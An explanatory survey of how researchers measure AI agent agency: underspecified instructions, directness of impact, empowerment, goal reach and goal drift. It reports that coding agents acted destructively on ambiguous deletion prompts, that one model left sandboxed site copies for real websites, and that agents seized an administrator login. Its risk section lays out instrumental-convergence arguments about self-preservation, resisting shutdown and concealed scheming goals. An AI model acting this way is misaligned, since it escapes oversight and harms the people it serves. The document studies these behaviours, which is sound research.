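Researchers tested for underspecification by training models repeatedly and changing only arbitrary details, such as the random seed that sets a model's starting values. Models with nearly identical test scores behaved differently on tests designed to probe particular weaknesses. This happened in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records.

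A system can have this problem without any freedom in how it does its job. A program that labels X-rays "healthy" or "diseased" doesn't choose a method, but its training may have left open whether it relies on the lungs or on a mark that one hospital's scanner leaves in the corner of the image. In all three senses of underspecification, several solutions fit the same specification. But in D'Amour and colleagues' sense, the choice between them happens before anyone uses the system, so it doesn't measure how much a user delegates.

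### Where the frameworks put it

Chan and colleagues treat underspecification and long-term planning as separate dimensions. A rater can therefore record that one agent plans far ahead under detailed orders while another acts briefly under loose ones. Their framework has no dimension for breadth, and a high score for underspecification doesn't imply that an agent's goals are broad. AlphaGo would score high because its designers didn't tell it which moves to play, but it plays only one game.

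Kasirzadeh and Gabriel address underspecification in three of their four dimensions. GC.5, the top level of goal complexity, includes the ability to interpret underspecified objectives. Their description of autonomy includes working without step-by-step guidance. They also associate higher levels of generality with systems whose behaviour nobody has specified in advance. On that reading, an irrigation agent that works out its own watering schedule would seem more general than one that follows a timetable, although both can only water trees.

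The AI Agent Index, by Staufer and colleagues, puts handling "under-specified instructions" under generality. It puts "make money" under goal complexity, along with long-term planning and the ability to accept a task without step-by-step instructions. Handling a vague request can therefore count as evidence of breadth under one criterion and be grouped with long-term planning under another. This hardly affected which products entered the index, since an agent had to meet all the criteria, but it would matter to anyone who used the criteria as separate scores. An agent that handles vague requests in only one line of work would get credit for breadth it doesn't have. Staufer and colleagues relied on public information and ran no experiments, so the index can't show how well any agent handles such requests.

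### Counting the open choices

One way to measure an instruction's underspecification is to list the choices it leaves open, count the acceptable combinations, and take the base-2 logarithm of that count. The result is in bits, and each doubling of the count adds one bit.

Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues (2025) provide the theory behind such a count in *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs*. They treat all solutions that meet the stated requirements as equally likely, because the agent doesn't know which the user prefers. The Shannon entropy of N such solutions is log₂ N bits. The most informative yes-or-no question halves the set, so its answer removes one bit. If an instruction leaves 12 bits undecided, settling everything takes 12 such questions.

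Suppose a gardener tells the irrigation agent to water once a week for twelve weeks, on either Monday or Thursday. Somebody else asks the office assistant to order Maria a leaving present within ten minutes. The assistant can choose from 16 kinds of present, 16 versions of each, and 16 messages for the card.

| | Watering | Present |
|---|---|---|
| Open choices | 12, with 2 options each | 3, with 16 options each |
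| Combinations | 2¹² = 4,096 | 16³ = 4,096 |
| Underspecification | 12 bits | 12 bits |
| Run time | 12 weeks | 10 minutes |
| What the agent can decide | The day of the week | Anything from flowers to theatre tickets |

If an instruction leaves n independent choices with k options each, its underspecification score is n × log₂ k. A longer task usually increases n, and a wider range of outcomes usually increases k, so a long, narrow task and a short, broad one can get the same score. Reporting n and k separately would preserve much of the difference between them.

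The count also depends on who decides what is acceptable. Maria's manager may think only four of the 16 kinds of present suit an office, which leaves 1,024 combinations, or 10 bits. Someone who considers the card's messages interchangeable would count 256 combinations, or 8 bits. If the gardener cares what hour the valves open, each week of watering has 48 options instead of two, and the count for the same instruction rises to about 67 bits.

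Kobalczyk and colleagues distinguish requirements, which a solution either meets or doesn't, from preferences, which vary between people. They call a task ambiguous if some solutions meet all the stated requirements but aren't what the user wants. This definition helps separate an unstated method from a vague goal. If the manager would be happy with any of the 4,096 presents, the request leaves a lot open but isn't ambiguous. If only 1,024 would satisfy the manager, two of the 12 bits concern something the manager cares about but didn't mention.

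How much an agent's answers vary is an unreliable substitute for this count. As Kobalczyk and colleagues point out, a model may give many different answers to a perfectly clear problem because the problem is too hard for it.

A count of bits also doesn't measure how much harm a wrong choice could do. An agent told to delete "the old database" that finds two old ones has only one bit to decide, but deleting the wrong one could do far more damage than watering on the wrong day for twelve weeks.

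### Rating instructions by hand

The best-known attempt to rate underspecification was a review of SWE-bench, a test for programming agents. Each SWE-bench task gives an agent a real problem report from one of 12 open-source software projects, along with the project's code, and hidden tests decide whether the agent's repair works. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 software developers reviewed 1,699 of these tasks. Three developers rated each task's underspecification from 0 to 3, where 0 meant that the report was clear and 2 or 3 meant that the task should be discarded. OpenAI kept the most severe of the three ratings.

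By this rule, 38.3% of the tasks had underspecified descriptions, and 61.1% had tests that might reject a valid solution. OpenAI removed 68.3% of the tasks for these or other faults and built a new set of 500, SWE-bench Verified, from the rest.

Keeping the most severe rating raises these percentages. If three developers each independently flagged 15% of the tasks, together they would flag about 39% (1 − 0.85³). The 38.3% is the share of tasks in which at least one of the three developers saw a serious gap, and a majority vote would have produced a lower figure. OpenAI acknowledges that the filter probably removed too many tasks, but wanted to be confident in those it kept.

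The developers also estimated how long each repair would take, assuming the task had no faults. This gave task length and underspecification separate ratings, which most of the frameworks don't provide.

For a test designer, underspecification is a defect. In one SWE-bench task, the fix had to produce a warning worded exactly as the project's programmers had agreed in a discussion the agent couldn't see, so even a skilled agent couldn't have worked it out. Chan and colleagues, by contrast, treat working without detailed instructions as a sign of agency. That makes sense for a literature review, which can be done well in many different ways.

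Later checks found problems that the three developers had missed. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model hadn't solved consistently. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks. In 18.8%, the hidden tests checked for functions that weren't mentioned in the description. The percentages don't apply to all 500 tasks in the set, because these 138 were the most suspicious. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the test, partly because of these faults and partly because models had seen some of the answers in training.

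OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports a similar check of SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor with 731 public tasks. AI agents reviewed the tasks and a researcher made the final decision, which classed 200 as broken for any reason. Human engineers classed 249 as broken. OpenAI let the agents read each project's code because nearby code often resolves an apparent gap in the instructions. For example, a request to add a setting may not mention where to store it, but the answer is obvious if all the other settings are in one file. A rater can judge how underspecified an instruction is without running an agent, but has to read it together with everything the agent could look up.

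### Removing details to see what agents do

Almost every test of agents, including METR's, lets the agent choose its method, so ordinary success rates already provide some evidence about underspecification in Chan and colleagues' sense. Several benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 also remove part of the goal, or facts and rules the agent needs, and record whether it asks, guesses or fails.

*Ambig-SWE* (2025) studies underspecification using tasks from SWE-bench Verified. It separately tests whether an agent notices that information is missing, asks a useful question and uses the answer. Agents performed up to 74% better when they interacted with a user than when they worked alone.

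Some gaps only become visible once the work has started. The tasks in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) have missing or contradictory details that an agent discovers as it explores the files and runs the code. With complete information, models solved 75 to 89% of the tasks in at least one of three attempts. When they had a tool for asking a human but had to judge for themselves when to use it, they solved only 4 to 24%.

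In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed details from longer tasks to produce 285 variants, then ran agents on each one. They labelled a variant "outcome-critical" if the agents always failed, "divergent" if the results varied, and "benign" if the agents reliably worked out what was missing. Success depended heavily on the kind of detail removed. On one set of tool-use tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded at least once in three attempts on 92% of the variants that lacked background knowledge, but on only 37% of those that lacked a constraint, such as a threshold or time limit. However, the labels depend on the tested agents as well as the instruction, so a variant that is outcome-critical for these agents could be benign for one that is better at guessing what is missing.

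Models also differ greatly in how often they ask. On tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, Pu and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 asked a simulated user for help in 81% of runs, while Google's Gemini 3 Flash never did. Asking raised GPT-5.2's success rate from 69% to 91%, but across the three sets of tasks, a model acting as judge found unnecessary questions in 38% of the runs in which GPT-5.2 asked anything. Instructions also affect how often a model asks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions when told that the user was waiting to answer, and 124 when told that the user was a busy executive.

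Guessing what a prompt means is riskier when an agent can delete things. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 32 versions of the prompt for each of 69 software maintenance jobs, such as removing an old copy of some code. They kept the files and tools the same and varied only how clearly the prompt identified the action, its target and the damage a mistake could do. They tested five combinations of model and agent software, with requests for confirmation switched off.

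When the prompt named the exact target, 67.9% of the runs in which an agent acted had the intended effect and no other (safe success). When the prompt used a phrase that could fit several objects, such as "the old one", the figure fell to 8.6%. The agents still acted in about 60% of runs with the vaguest targets, compared with 71% when the target was clear. Making the intended action unclear reduced safe success less, from 50.9% to 29.4%. Warning signs that a mistake would affect a shared system made almost no difference to how often the agents acted. Some of the models were small ones from 2025, and newer models may be more careful. Even so, the results show that counting bits can be very misleading, because picking one of four old files is a choice of only two bits.

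*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) made a broader comparison, using 48 tasks. Each task had one complete version and six in which the goal, the context or the constraints were either ambiguous or missing. Five models attempted every version three times in each of four harnesses (the software that manages a model's tools and loop), for a total of 20,160 runs.

| What the instruction lacked | Task completed | Task completed within all the rules |
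|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 76.5% |
| The goal | 13.8% | 12.5% |
| Context, such as which files to use | 21.0% | 19.4% |
| The constraints | 77.5% | 0.0% |

The last row reflects the instructions more than the agents' skill. Huang and colleagues judged every run by the original rules, so an agent that had never seen them could succeed only by luck or unusual caution. The low completion rates for missing goals also need careful interpretation, because nobody answered the agents' questions and an agent that sensibly stopped to ask counted as not having finished.

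To estimate how much answers to the agents' questions would have helped, Huang and colleagues took each run in which an agent asked a question and replaced its result with that agent's average on the complete version of the task. When the goal was missing, the estimated success rate rose from 12.5% to 36.6%. When constraints were missing, it reached only 3.2%, because agents rarely asked about rules that nobody had mentioned.

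Performance on complete instructions was a poor guide to performance on incomplete ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest success rates of the five models when nothing was missing, but came fourth and fifth on average across the incomplete versions. The harness also affects how often a model asks for clarification. In Ji and colleagues' tests, the same OpenAI model asked in 31.8% of runs in the company's own Codex software and in 10.5% in another program, OpenCode. Coping with underspecification therefore needs to be tested separately, on the model and harness that people will use. The test would also need to last longer than those in AM-Bench, which ended after five minutes, to show whether an agent keeps to the same interpretation of a vague goal for weeks.

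## Directness of impact: what an agent can change without a human in between

Chan and colleagues define directness of impact as the degree to which a system's actions affect the world without a human mediating or intervening. *The AI Agent Index* (2025), a forerunner of Staufer and colleagues' index, loosens this to "little to no human mediation". For example, an agent that can delete files itself could delete the wrong one if it misreads "the old file". If it can only suggest the deletion, somebody has a chance to notice the mistake first.

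### Acting directly and working alone

Chan and colleagues say that autonomy corresponds most closely to directness of impact, but they avoid the word because it combines several properties they want to keep apart. Their example is the factory robots mentioned earlier, which work alone but lack agency in the paper's sense. The example doesn't fit their definition of directness very well, because a robot that welds car doors changes the doors with no human in between and so should score high on directness. Its confinement to the factory limits how far its effects spread, but none of their four dimensions covers that. The robot would still have little agency overall if its programmers had specified every movement, because it would score low on underspecification.

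Shavit and colleagues use a different dimension, independent execution, which is the extent to which a system can reliably achieve its goals with limited human intervention or supervision. Their example is a car with level 3 automation, which drives itself under certain conditions while the driver stays ready to take over. Bent treats independent execution and directness of impact as two terms for the same idea. They often rise together, but an agent can have either one without the other:

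- A research agent works alone all night on a report about which bridges need repair. Its independent execution is high, but its directness is low, because engineers read the report and decide what to do.
- A trainer watches a new warehouse robot all day, ready to stop it. Its independent execution is low, but every box it moves is a direct effect.

Shavit and colleagues also take reliability into account. They would rate an agent that sends half its emails to the wrong people lower than one that makes no mistakes, even though both affect the world equally directly.

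Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, judges direct impact by an agent's tools. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent, for example by editing a file or steering a drone. Stein treats autonomy as depending on how the agent is configured, since the same coding agent can ask permission at each step or finish a whole job from one prompt. Directness in Chan and colleagues' sense depends on both the tools and the configuration. A tool for sending email is an action tool, but if a person must approve every message, there is still a human in between.

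### The efficacy matrix

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use a broader dimension, efficacy, which is an agent's ability to perceive its environment and have a causal impact on it. In their 2025 preprint, efficacy depends on how much an agent can change and on how consequential its environment is for human life. A later version of the framework in *Nature* keeps efficacy as one of the four dimensions, according to the abstract reprinted by The Living Library.

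One framework distinguishes four levels of impact. An agent at the lowest level can only observe. One with constrained impact makes small changes that are usually local and temporary. Intermediate impact is substantial and lasting, and comprehensive impact approaches full control of the environment.

There are three kinds of environment. A simulated environment has fixed boundaries, and people can often reset it. In a mediated environment, the agent affects the outside world only through humans who interpret its output or act on it. In a physical environment, the agent affects tangible objects without human help. Combining impact and environment gives a score from E.0 to E.5.

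| Environment | Can only observe | Constrained impact | Intermediate impact | Comprehensive impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | E.0 | E.1 | E.2 | E.3 |
| Mediated | E.0 | E.2 | E.3 | E.4 |
| Physical | E.0 | E.3 | E.4 | E.5 |

Once an agent can do more than observe, each step down or to the right adds one point. E.3 can therefore describe a program that controls every detail of a simulated city, an adviser with substantial influence over its clients, or a robot arm that can move only one small lever. The program in the simulated city may affect nobody outside it. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call the levels heuristics and say the weights given to the environments may need adjusting. They also name speed, scale and reversibility as possible additions.

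Kasirzadeh and Gabriel place AlphaGo at E.1, ChatGPT-3.5 at E.2, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools at E.3 and Waymo's self-driving car at E.4. AlphaGo's rating depends heavily on what a rater counts as control. They rate its impact as constrained because it can't change the rules and affects only the result of the game. A rater could instead treat its ability to win almost any game as comprehensive impact, which would give E.3.

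### A financial adviser with and without a trading account

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel introduce efficacy by comparing an AI financial adviser that can only recommend trades with one that can execute transactions worth millions of dollars. The adviser that only recommends trades works in a mediated environment, because a client has to act on its advice, and it scores E.2 if its impact is constrained.

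The second adviser sends its orders straight to a broker's computer, and none of the three environments fits it.

| Environment | Why it doesn't fit | Score if impact is constrained |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated | The trades are real, and nobody can reset the market | E.1 |
| Mediated | No human passes on the orders | E.2 |
| Physical | Shares are not tangible objects | E.3 |

If a rater chose "mediated" for both advisers, they would get the same score, even though only one needs a client's consent. The rater could separate them by raising the second adviser's impact to intermediate. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel seem to do something similar with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They describe its environment as primarily mediated but give the model a higher score than ChatGPT-3.5, partly because it can affect the world more directly through calls to other software. The level of impact then represents both how much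 an agent changes and whether a human stands in between.

*Physical AI* (2026) describes the second adviser's situation more clearly. A digital agent's immediate actions are digital, and any physical consequences come about through an external system, which may be a person but may also be a broker's software or a water pump's controller. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* includes such agents in its scale of environments, which runs from copies that testers can reset, through live digital services, to shared social and physical settings. Bent's dimension for environmental interaction also includes digital environments, but its levels mainly describe how flexibly an agent chooses and combines actions, so they wouldn't show whether an order needs a client's approval.

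There are good reasons to rank physical environments highest. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) points out that digital environments are easy to copy and reset, while physical ones add constraints of time and irreversibility. But in the case of a trading system, only a test copy is easy to reset. On the live system, a mistaken order for a million shares may be harder to undo than a robot putting a box on the wrong shelf.

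### Empowerment

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest that a measure called empowerment could show how much control an agent has. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment*, introduced it in 2005 to describe how much an agent's actions can influence what its own sensors later detect. They treat the environment as a communication channel, with the agent's actions as the message sent and its later sensor readings as the message received. Empowerment is the capacity of this channel, the largest amount of information that can pass through it:

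Empowerment = max I(A; S), where I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A).

A is the agent's action, or a sequence of actions, and S is the later sensor reading. H(S) is the Shannon entropy of the reading, which measures how unpredictable it is. H(S | A) is the unpredictability that remains once the action is known. The maximum is over all probability distributions over the available actions, so empowerment depends on what an agent could do rather than what it usually does.

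Suppose the irrigation agent can either open the valve or keep it closed, and a sensor reads "wet" or "dry" the next morning. If the reading always matches the action, the agent can make both readings equally likely by choosing each action half the time. H(S) is then 1 bit, H(S | A) is 0, and the agent's empowerment is 1 bit. If the valve is stuck, the action doesn't affect the reading, so empowerment is 0. If the reading doesn't match the action one day in ten, whichever action the agent took, empowerment is about 0.53 bits.

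Now suppose the agent can't operate the valve and has to tell a gardener what to do. If the gardener always obeys, empowerment is still 1 bit. If she does the opposite one day in ten, it is 0.53 bits, the same as with the faulty sensor. The gardener is just another source of noise in this calculation, so empowerment measures the agent's influence whether or not it is direct.

The measure also doesn't reflect how much the influence matters. A valve that waters a flowerpot and one that floods a valley both give 1 bit if each has two distinguishable results. Effects the agent can't sense don't count, so if an agent sends a million emails and never detects any result, the emails add nothing to its score.

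Kasirzadeh and Gabriel treat empowerment as a number between 0 and 1, with comprehensive impact starting at 0.67. The original measure is not capped at 1, and some of Klyubin and colleagues' simulated agents had empowerment above 4 bits. Dividing an agent's empowerment by the maximum its sensors allow would produce a scale from 0 to 1. But the irrigation agent fully controls its only sensor, so it would score 1 and appear to have comprehensive impact.

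### Why nobody can calculate it for the open internet

Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in an introduction also called *Empowerment*, show that in a world without chance, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable sensor states an agent can reach. On an open grid where an agent can stay put or move one square in any of four directions, it can reach 5 squares in one step and 61 in five. If it can sense its position, its empowerment is about 2.3 bits over one step and 5.9 over five. The result therefore depends on the time horizon someone chooses.

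The number of action sequences grows much faster than the number of squares. With five actions, there are nearly ten million possible sequences of ten steps. An agent that can follow any of 50 links on each web page has almost 100 quadrillion possible sequences of ten clicks, not counting anything it types.

A tester would also need to know what each sequence of actions causes. Watching the agent alone can mislead, because it may tend to act when something was going to happen anyway. If an office assistant sends reminders only to customers who are about to pay, the reminders will seem more effective than they are. Salge and colleagues' definition therefore requires knowing the effects of deliberately chosen actions. On the live internet, a tester can't return a forum to its earlier state to see what a different comment would have caused.

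A tester could ask for the agent's own predictions instead, but these may be wrong. *Active Inference* (2026) distinguishes objective empowerment, based on the true effects of actions, from subjective empowerment, based on the agent's beliefs about those effects. An agent that wrongly believes its email tool is switched off has less subjective empowerment than objective empowerment. Objective empowerment is what matters to people the agent might email, because the tool still works.

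In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) developed an approximation of empowerment that works on text. It averages over actions agents actually take instead of finding the maximum, and it converts text into numbers so that two descriptions of the same situation count as similar. In simple games where the researchers could calculate the true value, the estimates followed it closely.

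In a test of four models on copies of real websites, the estimate correlated strongly with task performance for three of the four kinds of site (0.83 to 0.94), but the correlation over all four was only 0.39. One model got a high estimate despite poor results because in 40% of its runs it left the copies for real websites, where it reached many irrelevant pages.

Their most useful result for directness comes from a test in which agents had to find an administrator's password and log in. The average estimate was 0.27 bits when agents typed valid login details and −0.09 bits when they typed invalid ones. The true value can't be negative, so these figures are rough, but the method picked out a moment when an agent gained access to much more of the site.

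### How much time and breadth reach the world

Directness is separate from how long an agent pursues a goal and how broad its goals and skills are. The irrigation agent can open the valves itself or send instructions to a gardener. Either way, its goal extends to the tenth harvest and covers one orchard, and it can do only one kind of work. The office assistant keeps its full range of skills even if its employer lets it write drafts but not send anything.

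Run time is a partial exception because it is defined as ending when a human steps in. If the gardener has to approve each day's watering, a ten-year run becomes thousands of one-day runs, but the agent's temporal reach and the length of its tasks stay the same.

Directness affects how much of an agent's work takes effect unchecked. If the irrigation agent makes the wrong decision one day in a hundred, it will make about 36 mistakes in ten years. If it acts directly, it will carry out all of them. If a gardener reviews its decisions first and catches three in four mistakes, only about nine will affect the trees. In a week, the agent would probably make no mistakes, so the gardener's check matters more the longer the agent runs.

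An agent can have broad capabilities but be able to use only a few of them to affect anything without a person's help. An office assistant, for example, might be able to draft contracts, invoices and emails but have permission to send only calendar invitations. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) uses the word "affordances" for what limits an agent's possible actions. Because affordances can differ between kinds of work, a single directness score for the assistant would hide which kinds it can carry out without a person.

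Human approval also limits volume. Someone who spends two minutes checking each email can approve at most 240 in an eight-hour day, however many the assistant writes. If the person approves everything without reading it, the limit rises and the protection disappears. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* likewise warns against treating a takeover button as proof of effective control. To judge directness, an assessor therefore needs to know whether a human is present and how often that person changes or stops something.

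### Advice that millions of people follow

Indirect influence can have larger effects than direct action. Suppose ten million people ask a chatbot whether to sell their shares, and it tells them all to sell. If one in a hundred follows the advice, 100,000 people sell. An agent that trades directly for one client may sell only a few hundred shares, yet a ranking by directness would place it above the chatbot.

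People who receive advice can refuse it, and in this example 99% do. But their decisions may be a weak safeguard if all of these people rely on the same source and have no other way to check it. Chan and colleagues cite research finding that people in emergencies will follow a robot into further danger.

An agent can have a direct impact by changing people. Chan and colleagues note that a predictive algorithm may shift users' interests instead of getting better at predicting them, and they count this as an increase in agency. The algorithm needs no human intermediary for this effect, because the user is what changes. A rater who looked only for actions such as payments or deleted files would miss it. Song and colleagues' empowerment measure could miss it too, since they acknowledge that it doesn't capture indirect influence on others' beliefs and decisions.

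The objection is a good reason not to measure total impact by directness, but Chan and colleagues' definition doesn't require that. Directness, as they define it, depends on whether a person has a chance to intervene before an effect occurs. An assessor could record the number of people affected separately. The chatbot would then have low directness and a very large scale, and the trading agent the reverse. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's matrix can score influential advice as high as E.4, but the score alone wouldn't show whether it came from advice to millions of people or from a self-driving car.

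## The reach of the goal an agent pursues

Two office assistants may run on the same model with the same tools, so both can draft contracts, send emails and pay bills. If one has to file today's invoices and the other has to keep the company profitable, their capabilities are equally broad, but the second has a much broader and longer-term goal. A program that can only open and close one valve may still have a goal with no end date, such as "keep water flowing through this pipe".

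A simple formula helps to keep the parts of a goal apart:

value = Σ w(t) × u(xₜ).

Here xₜ is the state of the world on day t, u is a score for how good that state is, and w(t) is the weight the goal gives that day. Goal breadth depends on how much of the world can change u. For the first assistant, only one folder of invoices can change u, while for the second, customers, suppliers, staff and competitors all can. Temporal reach is the last day on which w(t) is above zero. The formula doesn't include the agent's skills.

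None of the five frameworks has a dimension for the time horizon or breadth of goals. Chan and colleagues come closest when they compare an AI system to an agent in economics, who acts for somebody else (the principal). They link long-term planning, one of their four dimensions, to the principal's goals, which may be far in the future, but their definition of it covers only decisions and predictions. Another dimension, goal-directedness, is the degree to which a system acts as if it were designed or trained to achieve a particular quantifiable objective. That objective can be of any size, so a thermostat that holds a room at 20 degrees fits the description well.

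### Why reach matters for risk

Many arguments about dangerous AI start from instrumental convergence, which Uuk and colleagues summarise. A sufficiently goal-directed agent will tend to gather resources, preserve itself and resist interference, because these help with almost any objective. How much they help depends on the goal's reach. A computer that is only available from Monday is useless to an agent whose goal ends on Friday, but an agent with an endless goal could use it every day afterwards and so has more reason to take a risk now to get it. *Technical Report* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) cites Joseph Carlsmith's 2023 work on scheming, in which a model hides its real aims, for the related point that the danger grows substantially if the model can hold on to a deceptive goal over a long time.

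A goal with a short time horizon isn't necessarily safe. An agent that has to deliver a report by Friday still has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off on Thursday. With a longer horizon, an agent has such reasons for longer, and resources it could use later are worth more to it.

Sceptics can object that there is little evidence of real systems behaving like this. Uuk and colleagues judged loss of control only "weakly plausible" on the studies they reviewed, and no study was sound enough to support a stronger finding that a dangerous property was present. They point out that this is a judgement about the evidence, not a probability. The studies covered models up to mid-2025, and the behaviour might appear only in more capable ones. The argument could therefore still be right, but these points don't support it. The review also doesn't test the role of reach, because the reach of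 a goal is not one of the eight properties it covers.

### Scoring how well a goal predicts behaviour

The "as if" in Chan and colleagues' definition resembles the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that we may attribute a goal to a system when doing so helps us predict what it does. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turned this idea into a numerical measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG).

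Their example is a mouse in the middle of a row of squares, with cheese to its left or right. The mouse moves towards the cheese 80% of the time. The calculation goes like this:

1. Choose the decision to study (left or right) and a candidate objective (1 point for getting the cheese, −1 for missing it).
2. Work out how a mouse with that objective would behave at every level of competence. At each level, assume that its behaviour is otherwise as random as possible, which is where "maximum entropy" comes from. The chance of moving towards the cheese is then e^β / (e^β + e^(−β)), where β is 0 for a mouse that moves at random and rises with competence.
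3. Find the level that best predicts the real mouse. Here β is ln 2, which gives 80%.
4. Score the prediction by the average logarithm of the probability it gave to what the mouse did: 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50.
5. Subtract the score for predicting a coin toss, ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69.

The mouse's MEG is 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, and one that moved at random would score 0. A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69, because a negative β predicts its moves perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give such a mouse a negative score instead.

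If nobody knows the objective, researchers can score a set of candidate objectives and keep the highest score. Either way, they need to know how the agent behaves, which decisions to examine, which objectives to consider and how other strategies would perform in the same environment. A log of past behaviour isn't enough, because it doesn't show what would have happened if the agent had acted differently.

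### Why a high score doesn't reveal a goal's size

MEG is a sum over decisions, so an agent that makes more decisions can get a higher score. The irrigation agent opens or closes a valve once a day for ten years, so it could score up to 3,650 × ln 2, or about 2,530. The planting agent chooses once among three varieties of tree, so it could score at most ln 3, or about 1.1, although its goal extends thirty years ahead.

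Dividing by the number of decisions would remove this effect, but the score would still favour nearby goals. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent's decisions can affect a later outcome only through an earlier one, its MEG for the earlier outcome is at least as high as for the later one. In their example, an agent directed at next week must also be directed at tomorrow. This helps anyone who only wants to detect goal-directedness, since they needn't look far ahead. But choosing the objective with the highest score will tend to understate how far an agent's goal reaches. In the extreme case, any agent that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score for the "goal" of taking exactly the actions it takes.

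The same bias affects breadth. In one experiment, MacDermott and colleagues calculated an agent's best possible behaviour on a small grid with a cliff along one side, while enlarging the target area in stages. As the target grew, the score for the true objective fell, because reaching a big target is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to reach it. The score for the best-fitting objective stayed high. The agent always headed for the nearest target squares, so the narrower goal of reaching those squares predicted its moves better than the goal it was pursuing.

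### How hard a model tries

A model that does badly at a task may lack the ability, or it may have the ability and not use it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two with this formula:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result its abilities predict − random result).

Suppose the task is to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Random choices give 15 cm on average, a model's abilities predict 17 cm, and its towers average 16.5 cm. The model gains 1.5 cm over random choices out of a predicted 2 cm, so its goal-directedness is 1.5/2, or 0.75. A weak model can score 1 if it fully uses the abilities it has.

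The researchers used simulated blocks between 5 and 10 cm high. A model could measure a block as often as it liked, but each reading had a random error, typically about a tenth of the block's height. They first tested separate abilities, such as estimating one block's height, thinking of possible arrangements and carrying out a given plan. They used the results to simulate how well each model should do on four larger tasks. The first was the two-block tower. The second was to divide blocks of known height into two towers as equal as possible. The third added building those towers while the program sometimes changed the model's actions or showed it irrelevant text, and the fourth combined everything. They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025.

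Most models fell short of what their abilities predicted, especially when they had to measure blocks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably measure again, but went ahead with a poor arrangement instead. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, but not to the predicted level.

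The models ranked similarly on all four tasks, which suggests that the score measures something fairly stable about them. Newer models may well score higher, but even a perfect score would mean only that a model used all its relevant ability on a task that ends once the towers are built. The score doesn't measure how far ahead a model's goals reach, because a model could try just as hard at a goal lasting five minutes as at one lasting a century.

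### Keeping to a goal over a long run

Researchers who study goal drift test whether an agent keeps the goal it started with. Arike and colleagues put agents in charge of a fund in a simulated stock market and told them either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies in the fund. News articles and emails then pushed each agent towards the opposite goal. The drift score runs from 0 to 1. If an agent puts 80% of its available money into shares that serve its original goal without this pressure and 60% with it, its score is 0.2.

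With plainly worded instructions, the four models' scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit, and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. Telling the models explicitly to ignore the other goal reduced drift significantly. In a harder version, the agents had to pursue profits for a while as a step towards cutting emissions, then switch back to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of pursuing profits, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet hardly drifted after 64 steps, or more than 90,000 tokens.

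The length of the run doesn't seem to be the main cause of the drift. When Arike and colleagues replaced the profit-seeking steps with meaningless text of the same length, most of the drift disappeared. The drift increased when they filled the record with examples of the agent giving nonsense replies. They suspect that agents copy the pattern of their own earlier behaviour, though most of the correlations behind this explanation weren't statistically significant.

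Newer models resist the pressure much better. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) found almost no drift over 30 steps in any model except GPT-4o mini. In another test, the newer models took over a fund that GPT-4o mini had already steered away from its goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5.1 recovered reliably across versions of this test. In the longest version, most models put new money into the right shares but failed to sell the wrong ones.

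These experiments measure persistence, which is different from reach. Each step represents three months, so 30 steps cover seven and a half years of simulated trading. But "maximise profits" doesn't specify the period over which profits count. An agent concerned only with the current quarter and one concerned with all future profits could both get a drift score of zero if they bought the same shares.

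### Money now or more money later

Questions about delayed rewards come closer to measuring w(t), the weight a goal gives to each day. Researchers usually ask a model to choose between a smaller sum now and a larger one later, and vary the amounts until its choice changes.

Estimates of how steeply language models discount the future differ widely. *LLM economicus?* (2024) found that all the models tested discounted the future more steeply than people do. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite, with discount rates three to eight times lower than those of humans. It used a standard psychological questionnaire that measures delays in days, on which a reward loses half its value after about 77 days for people and after roughly 8 to 20 months for the models.

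*EconEvals* (2025) reports even more patience. Sixteen models chose, on a user's behalf, between $100 now and a larger sum up to five years later. Their choices implied annual interest rates from 3.8% for GPT-5 mini to 11.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A reward loses half its value in about 18 years at the lower rate and 6 years at the higher one. The models and the questions were both different, so these figures alone don't show how much of the gap comes from each.

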